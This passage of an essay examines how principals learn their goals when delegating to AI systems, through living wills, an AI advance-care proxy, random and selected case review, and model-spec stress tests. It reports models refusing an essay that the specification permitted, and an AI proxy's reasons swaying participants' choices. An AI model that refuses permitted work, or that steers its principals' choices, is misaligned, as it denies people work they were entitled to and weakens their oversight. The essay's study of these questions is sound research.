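2. *They must know what they will want.* When researchers described the same treatment to 201 older people in different ways, acceptance ranged from 12% to 30%, and 77% of them changed their minds at least once.
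3. *They must be able to say it.* When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the usual answer was that they didn't want to be a vegetable.
4. *The document must reach whoever decides.* Of 182 hospital patients who had completed a living will, only 16% had the form in their charts.
5. *That person must understand and follow it.* In one study, a quarter of patients received care that conflicted with their instructions.

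The fourth condition is mostly a filing problem, which an AI system could probably avoid. The third is closer to the director's difficulty. Early living wills were so general that doctors could not apply them. Lawyers and ethicists responded with long questionnaires that required patients to decide more than they could understand. They then tried "values histories", which recorded a patient's broad beliefs so that others could infer the answers, but these were vague again. A longer instruction from the director could have the same problem as the questionnaires if she has to settle conflicts she has never thought about.

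*Enough* is a polemic, and later evidence is more favorable to living wills. Maria Silveira and colleagues reported in 2010 that among Americans who had lost the capacity to decide before they died, 83% of those who had asked for limited care in a living will received it. Some would presumably have received it anyway. Fagerlin and Schneider would still consider recommending a living will to patients whose crisis is imminent and whose preferences are strong and specific, so they trust instructions more when people write them close to the decision.

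### From documents to conversations

Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that most people use a durable power of attorney, which names someone to decide on the patient's behalf. Choosing a person is simpler than choosing treatments for unknown illnesses, and the proxy will know more at the time of the decision than the patient could have known in advance. Many patients seem to want this arrangement. In two large American studies, between 71% and 78% preferred that their family and doctor make the final decision about resuscitation rather than follow the patient's stated preferences.

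Murali and colleagues go further, suggesting that advance care planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, instead of trying to record the right answers beforehand. They doubt that even repeated conversations can keep up with changing wishes. HPCO's *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, an Ontario hospice association's summary of a review of 40 studies, reports that the evidence does not show how often to review a plan or which patients to prioritise.

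This shift supports premise 2 because it rests on the view that abstract instructions are a poor substitute for a decision made with the facts at hand. But it does not require the principal to learn anything. A named proxy sees the case on the patient's behalf, as the director's deputy could, and about a third of the time the proxy may choose something the patient would not have chosen.

### An AI proxy

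Some people have nobody to name, and researchers have begun to ask whether software could represent them. In Singapore, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built a prototype called ACPAgent on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and tested it with 15 people aged 40 or over. Participants first selected what mattered to them in daily life and medical care, and rated how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. They then worked through five scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each scenario:

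1. The participant decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped.
2. ACPAgent made its own recommendation for that person and gave reasons.
3. The participant said whether they agreed and what the agent had missed. The agent used these answers in the next round.

The agent's recommendations matched participants' initial decisions in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Guessing the majority choice in each scenario would have matched 53. After reading the agent's reasons, participants accepted its recommendation in 9 of the 19 cases where they had first chosen differently, which raised agreement to 65 cases, or 86.7%. The reasons may have taught them something about their own values or simply persuaded them, and a single session could not show which. Nine of the 15 participants also revised at least one stated preference between rounds, although they had faced only imagined decisions.

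Some participants wanted such an agent to help them work out their values, or to let them rehearse decisions and raise the subject with elderly parents. Others wanted it to defend their wishes when relatives could not. One man recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. Others wanted a person to approve the agent's decisions. Sim and colleagues favour an intermediate role, in which the agent speaks up for what the patient has said but does not replace human oversight. One woman wanted a "buddy" that would adapt as her priorities changed with age, but worried about letting it keep learning and preferred the stability of fixed legal documents.

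### Where the comparison breaks down

A patient in a coma cannot correct her surrogate, who has to guess what she would have said at the time, and nobody can check the guess. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, only about 5% of intensive-care patients in the United States can make their own decisions about withholding or withdrawing life support. The director, by contrast, can stop the system, ask why it chose a list, and change her instruction before it chooses the next list, and the system can ask her when it is unsure.

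The director also gets more practice, since she could learn from a new theatre list every week, while a living will usually covers a few decisions at the end of life. Her own health does not depend on the outcome, so pain or fear is less likely to change her preferences. Evidence from patients may therefore overstate how quickly her goals would go out of date. It may also understate how much she doesn't know, because patients experience their illness, while she may never meet anyone on the waiting list.

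The power to intervene helps only if she uses it. People who write living wills can also revise them while they remain competent, often for many years. Yet Sim and colleagues note that people often plan once and rarely revisit the plan, partly because many do not know they can update the documents. Fagerlin and Schneider write that people also have trouble noticing when their views have changed.

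## Samples, hard cases and simulated choices in place of real decisions

Unlike a patient in a coma, the hospital director can correct her system every week, but she has time to review only a few of its decisions. If she can learn enough about her goals from those few, or from something that resembles real decisions, premise 4 is false and she can leave the rest to the system.

### Random samples

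Suppose a tradeoff arises in a proportion *p* of all decisions and the director reads *k* of them, chosen at random. Each one lacks the tradeoff with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Her chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| How often the tradeoff arises | Chance of seeing it in 100 decisions | Decisions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
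| 1 in 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

At three minutes each, reading 30,000 decisions would take her 1,500 hours, or three-quarters of a working year. The formula also holds only if she recognises the tradeoff when she sees it. If she overlooks it half the time, she has to read about twice as many decisions.

She can still use a random sample to estimate how much she is missing. Suppose she reads 100 decisions, of which 90 are of familiar kinds and the other ten each raise a conflict that appears only once in the sample. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this kind of estimate, crediting Alan Turing with the idea. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. Here that gives 10/100, so about one in ten of the system's next decisions will raise a kind of conflict she has not met.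 She would know that her goal probably has many gaps, but not what they are.

Some of those gaps won't matter. A conflict that arises once in 10,000 decisions isn't worth searching for if it delays a patient by ten minutes, but it may be if the patient loses the use of his legs. A random sample is equally likely to include either kind.

### Selecting hard cases

The director would do better to read only decisions that are likely to involve a conflict. For example, each week the system could work out the best theatre list for several values of *w*, the relief from one spinal operation relative to one cataract operation. It would show her both versions only if the list changed, say between *w* = 2 and *w* = 10, because otherwise her view of *w* would make no difference that week.

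Another method is to give the same case to several AI models and look at the cases where they disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used it to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They did not wait for conflicts to arise in real use but generated them:

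1. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Language models wrote a user's request for each pair in which the two values conflict. In one, a user who is about to address a board wants a paragraph saying that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. The language models also wrote versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.
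4. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The more the scores varied, the greater the disagreement.

The researchers analysed over 300,000 of the scenarios and found substantial disagreement across most of the models in more than 70,000. They had three AI judges check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges faulted all five answers in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer, so these cases are worth examining. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a reader would need to check about 270 random scenarios but only 58 with strong disagreement.

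Some cases exposed contradictions in the specification. Models are supposed to assume that users mean well and also to withhold dangerous information, but some requests could come from either a researcher or someone planning harm. Other cases exposed gaps. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the answers because the specification had no rule about which kind of refusal was better. The judges also often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the same rules.

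The study shows that researchers can produce conflicts in bulk and find the revealing ones with fairly little effort. It did not test whether the people who wrote the specification learned anything about what they wanted. A fivefold gain is also modest when a conflict is very rare. If the director spends an hour a week reading 20 decisions, she reads about 1,000 a year. With random reading, she has a 10% chance of seeing a conflict that arises once in 10,000 decisions. If selection makes the conflict 4.6 times as common in what she reads, as it did for the faulty cases here, her chance is 37%.

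### Who selects the cases

Whoever selects the cases also determines what the director can learn. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused, although the specification tells them to present views from any part of a spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, anyone who looked only at disagreements between models would have missed this case. Similarly, if every version of the hospital's system counts waiting time from the day a surgeon sees the patient, comparing versions won't show the director the weeks patients waited before that.

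The generated scenarios also include too few real biological and chemical risks, because the models that wrote them often refused to write about dangerous subjects. A principal who relied on these scenarios would see too few of the conflicts where a mistake could do the most harm.

Selection can also give the director a false idea of what is normal. Lawyers say that hard cases make bad law, because a rule that suits an unusual case may work badly in ordinary ones. If she reads only lists on which pain and numbers conflict, she may write a rule that delays hundreds of routine operations for little benefit. She should first check how the rule would have changed a random month of lists. She should still keep reading hard cases, because Hoeffler and Ariely found that easy choices made people more confident of their preferences without making them more consistent.

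### Questions before the work begins

An agent can also ask its principal about a conflict before it acts. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave four openly available models planning problems in which a person had goals that the model had not been told. None of the models asked a question unless told to, but their instructions were to name the hidden goals, which gave them little reason to ask. When instructed to ask questions, models did much better on some types of problem. Another language model played the person and had a full list of the person's goals, so the test covers principals who forgot to mention a goal, but not those who haven't yet decided what they want.

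*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested questions on people whose aims were less settled. Before an agent writes a program, the Aporia programming tool asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about what the program should do. For a system that manages papers submitted to a conference, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The programmer can read arguments for each answer and look at the relevant code. Each answer goes into a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit or add to at any time. Aporia writes tests to check that the finished program follows the list.

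Fourteen programmers each did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, which usually writes a plan for the user to approve. Both tools used the same model. One task was to decide who could see which details of a paper, and the other was to suggest reviewers. Participants made three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in reply to a question. The second difference is partly due to the tools' design, since Claude Code seldom asks questions. But nine participants said that Aporia's questions raised matters they had not considered, and one thought they would have missed at least five decisions without the questions.

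The programmers then described how their program behaved without looking at it. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Seven participants expressed doubts about their design while answering survey questions about the program they had made with Claude Code, and one realised that they had approved the plan too quickly. These people had seen a plan before the code existed and a working program afterwards, but some noticed what they had left undecided only when they were asked about it.

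This is good evidence against the strong claim that people learn what they want only from concrete decisions made during the work. It also fits the model by Kim and colleagues, in which a question that names the right option works as well as a draft. However, Kasibatla and colleagues measured whether people knew what their program did, not whether they would still want it to do that after a month of use.

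The method also has several weaknesses:

- The agent may never ask the question that matters. Participants could add decisions themselves, but only ones they had thought of.
- People may answer without thinking. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.
- People may decide things that have no connection to the actual system. The same participant excluded reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the system held no data on mentoring or funding.
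- The details that help people answer can also influence them. Another participant accepted a limit of three reviewers because the existing code had one, but would normally have said no.
- Early answers can be hard to undo. Three participants had difficulty changing direction partway through, which the researchers call "premature commitment".

The last weakness is the most serious for the director. Even if Aporia's method worked perfectly in the hospital, she would be asked whether anyone in severe pain should ever wait more than three months, and she could answer before she knew how many cataract patients the rule would delay. She needs a second question once the system has drawn up a list and can give her that number.

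### Rules written from cases

A group can also collect cases first and write its rules to fit them. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *PolicyCraft* with 68 students in two university classes, who spent three days writing rules for using generative AI in their own courses. About half of each class used the PolicyCraft software to post specific cases and vote on whether each should be allowed, regardless of the current rules. If the vote on a case contradicted a rule, the software flagged the rule for revision. The other students proposed, edited and discussed rules without these tools.

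One rule allowed students to brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". Another student added a case that they thought was acceptable but the rule would forbid. Most voters agreed with the student, someone rewrote the rule, and the new version eventually won majority support. This procedure addresses the problem Prothro and Grigg found, because people have to consider what a principle implies before they adopt it.

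| | Rules proposed | Rules with majority support |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, with cases | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Class 1, without | 31 | 7 (23%) |
| Class 2, with cases | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Class 2, without | 19 | 7 (37%) |

The percentages exaggerate the advantage in the second class, where the two groups had almost the same number of successful rules but the group without cases proposed more that failed. Students who used PolicyCraft did find it easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed with them. Their new rules and edits were also more often responses to a case that someone else had raised (32%, compared with 19%).

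Students from outside the classes, who did not know how each group had worked, saw no significant difference in quality between the two sets of rules. Some found the case-based rules clearer about what was allowed, while others found them too long to remember. The director could have the same problem if she adds a clause for every case she reads. Kuo and colleagues suggest publishing short rules with the cases that illustrate them, much as courts rely on both statutes and past decisions.

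The study is the closest of these trials to a hospital board's situation, because several people had to agree and would have to live with the result. It does not show whether the students still supported their rules at the end of the term. PolicyCraft could also suggest invented cases, but students used its AI assistants only 26 times, and some said they preferred real cases because the invented ones were too similar and less reliable. *PolicyPad* (2025) proposes a similar process in which groups of experts draft rules for language models and revise them while working through scenarios of conversations with users.

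### Hypothetical choices

The director could also practise on invented theatre lists. She would face the tradeoff, but no patient would wait longer because of her answer, and she might choose differently if one did. Economists, who have studied this problem mostly with purchases, call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay *hypothetical bias*.

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies from 47 papers and found an average gap of 21% between hypothetical and real willingness to pay. The gap was larger for more valuable products and for speciality goods. An earlier review by Foster and Burrows, cited in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, found that the median hypothetical amount was 39% above the real one.

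A gap of that size need not mislead the director, because she needs only the ratio *w*, which would stay the same if she overstated the value of both operations by 21%. But the gap tends to grow with the value of the product. Suppose her real *w* is 3.5, so that the cataract list is better by 60 to 52.5. If she overstates the value of a cataract operation by 10% and that of a spinal operation by 30%, her answers will imply a *w* of 3.5 × 1.3/1.1, or about 4.1. The spinal list is better whenever *w* is above 4, so the system would switch to the wrong list.

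The gap can also go in the opposite direction. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* reports that people bid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when they might really have to eat them than when the question was hypothetical. They always answered the hypothetical question first, which may have affected the result. If the finding holds more widely, the director working from an invented list may underestimate how much she would dislike telling a real patient to wait another three months.

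Researchers disagree about whether it helps to have people choose between options instead of naming a price. According to *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, studies generally find a smaller gap between hypothetical and real decisions when people choose. Yet Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer what people would pay from other answers, overestimated real payments more than direct questions did. Aoki and Akai's *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* (2022) describes an experiment in Japan in which people chose between mandarin oranges with different prices and carbon footprints. People in the laboratory were willing to pay almost the same amount for each gram of carbon saved whether the choice was real (0.53 yen) or hypothetical (0.52 yen).

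None of these results transfers directly to the hospital, where the director allocates theatre hours rather than her own money. People probably overstate what they would pay partly because they forget what else they need the money for. A theatre list limits this error because it has only 60 hours and shows which patients lose their place.

The director can also make one of her practice choices real. In experiments, researchers sometimes have people make many choices and then carry out one of them at random. She could choose one list from each of 20 pairs, knowing that the system will use a randomly selected one of her choices next week. Each choice then has a one in 20 chance of affecting patients, so she has a reason to take it seriously.

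People can learn about their preferences from imaginary decisions even if they would answer somewhat differently in real ones. In the test of an AI proxy in Singapore, such imaginary decisions led people to revise their stated preferences.

### Models that predict the principal

An agent could also learn to predict the director's choices and stop asking her. This would take almost none of her time and would cover every decision, including conflicts too rare to appear in any sample she could read.

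However, a model fitted to her past choices can only estimate what she would choose with the experience she had when she made them. Suppose she has picked the cataract list in 98 of the last 100 weeks and has never read a spinal patient's file. The model predicts that she will pick it again, and it is probably right about next week. But if two directors with identical records read such files, one might add a limit for severe pain and the other might change nothing. Data about their past choices would not predict this difference. Once the model decides on her behalf, she also stops producing new choices to train it on.

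The philosopher L. A. Paul argues more generally in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, both teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Paul concludes that people cannot decide whether to have such experiences by imagining how much they will value the outcome. A model that knows only what a person wanted before the experience has a similar problem.

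The model might be able to predict the change too. Suppose it had data on a hundred other directors before and after they read such files. If 80 of them added a limit for severe pain, the model could predict that this director probably would too, without her having to read anything. This seems right for changes that affect most people in the same way, and accurate predictions would answer much of the argument about delegation.

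For now, accuracy is a problem even in a simpler task, since GPT-6 Astra usually failed to recognise changed preferences in the test by Li and colleagues. Better models may fix this, but not two other difficulties. The data exist only because the hundred other directors read the files, and if every hospital hands its lists to a model, nobody will produce data about new kinds of conflict. Even an accurate prediction also would not show whether the change is an improvement. A model might predict that a woman in labour will want more pain relief than she had planned, but that would not settle which wish to follow.

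Predicting whether files would change the director's goal is perhaps more useful for deciding which ones to show her. If the model estimates a 30% chance that one set would change her goal and a 1% chance for another, she should read the first set, and read it before she sees the model's estimates, because people in the choice blindness experiments adopted preferences that others had falsely attributed to them.

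### Which decisions people want to keep

Principals may also have views about which decisions to keep. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 American adults between April and July 2026 how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. In 16% of answers people wanted the AI to do none of the task, and in 15% they wanted it to do all of it. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none".

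People who accepted some help also described how the AI should do the task. In 48% of the 2,156 usable answers, people asked the AI to carry out the task or take action itself. They explicitly kept the right to review, choose, override or make the final decision in only 8.8%. One person, for example, wanted an AI to find times for an appointment but ask for approval before confirming one.

The low figure suggests that a designer cannot rely on principals to ask for the decisions they would learn from, though the other 91% would not necessarily give up the final say. The question was about how the AI should work, and many people may have taken their own authority for granted. Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. A one-point rise in trust went with a rise of almost half a point in desired automation, both on five-point scales. If people keep decisions mainly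 because they distrust the AI, they may give those decisions up as it becomes more reliable, even if they still have more to learn from them.

Another participant wanted the AI to work alone but also wanted to "approve and review major changes". The AI has to judge which changes are major, so it again chooses what the participant reviews. Participants judged hypothetical scenarios instead of working with real agents, and the researchers warn that participants' preferences may change once they experience real errors and benefits.

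### Comparing the substitutes

| Substitute | Cost to the principal | Coverage | Realism | Who controls the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Very high for rare conflicts | Common conflicts | Real decisions | Nobody, if the draw is honest |
| Selected hard cases | Moderate | Conflicts the selection method can detect | Real decisions | Whoever designs the method |
| Generated conflicts | Low to produce, higher to review | Conflicts between values on the starting list | Invented | Whoever writes the list and the models that generate the cases |
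| Questions before the work | Minutes per task | Whatever the agent thinks to ask | A real task with no results yet | Mostly the agent |
| Rules written from cases | Days of group work | Cases that members raise | Real and invented cases | The group |
| Hypothetical choices | Minutes per choice | Any option that someone can describe | Low, unless some choices take effect | Whoever writes the options |
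| Predictive model | Almost none | Every decision | No new experience for the principal | Whoever chooses the data and trains the model |

The methods that take less effort generally give more control to the agent or its developer. It would therefore be sensible to use them to find conflicts and to use random samples to check for conflicts they miss. Of the 20 decisions the director reads each week, the system could select 15, and someone outside the project could draw the other five at random, or about 250 a year. If the system's method overlooks a conflict that arises in one decision in 100, she has a 92% chance of seeing it in the random draw within a year.

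For a conflict that arises once in 10,000 decisions, her chance is only 2.5%. She would have to rely on someone thinking of it in advance, or on a patient or surgeon telling her about it afterwards. The hospital could make such reports more likely by telling patients and surgeons which rule produced each list, so that they can recognise a conflict and know whom to tell.
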